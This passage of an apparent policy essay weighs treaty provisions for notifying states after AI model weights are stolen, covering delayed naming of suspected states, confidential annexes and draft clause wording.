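**Names only in later updates.** A fixed waiting period before naming a state would keep the most likely mistakes out of the first warning. Thirty days seems a reasonable minimum, although the Polish investigators still disagreed about the threat group at that point. Waiting alone doesn't make an accusation reliable, so the sender should also need high confidence and have to give its reasons. Requiring every sender to name someone by a deadline would only delay the problems of a compulsory name.

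**A separate attribution procedure.** Notices would deal only with the theft and the defence against it. Governments could then investigate together, ask an international body to help, or make a formal claim. Eichensehr thinks an international body should add to the present mix of accusers instead of replacing it, because accusations serve their purposes better when many organisations can make them. Keeping the other accusers also suits cases of stolen weights, since the body might take years to set up and much longer to answer. The weakness is that governments could put off attribution forever. Giving any recipient the right to request a progress report after 200 days would make delay a little harder, but the sender could still decline to name anyone.

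These designs fit together reasonably well. The best combination would keep names out of the first notice, permit them in an annex from the start, and permit them in updates to everyone once the evidence has improved. It would give up on forcing a reluctant government to reveal its suspicions, which a treaty probably couldn't achieve anyway. The wording might be:

- **First notice:** "Within 72 hours of confirming a theft, the notifying State shall tell all Parties what was taken, when and how, as far as it knows. The notice shall not name a suspected State."
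- **Kind of perpetrator:** "The notice shall give the suspected kind of perpetrator and a level of confidence, or state 'unknown' or 'not stated'."
- **Technical data:** "The notifying State may share technical data that helps Parties to detect the intruders, even if a reader could infer a suspect from it."
- **Confidential annex:** "The notifying State may name a suspected State in an annex to Parties on a list agreed before the theft. It shall give its level of confidence and identify any conclusion that it took from another government."
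- **Updates:** "After 30 days, the notifying State may name a suspected State to all Parties if it has high confidence and summarises its reasons."
- **Corrections:** "A State that no longer supports a name it has given shall promptly tell everyone to whom it gave that name."
- **Legal effect:** "No notice, annex or update is a claim of State responsibility unless it expressly makes one. Silence about the perpetrator waives no claim."

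The 72 hours run from confirmation, so a developer that sees a suspicious transfer would have time to rule out a faulty backup. A government could abuse this by never confirming the theft. Drafters could reduce that risk by also requiring a notice once a suspected theft has gone unexplained for, say, two weeks.

The technical data clause would let a sender share a server address even if it leads an expert straight to State X, because other developers need the address to search their own networks. A hostile sender could exploit the clause by choosing data that points to a rival, so recipients should still treat an address as evidence about a server and not about the government of the country where it is located.
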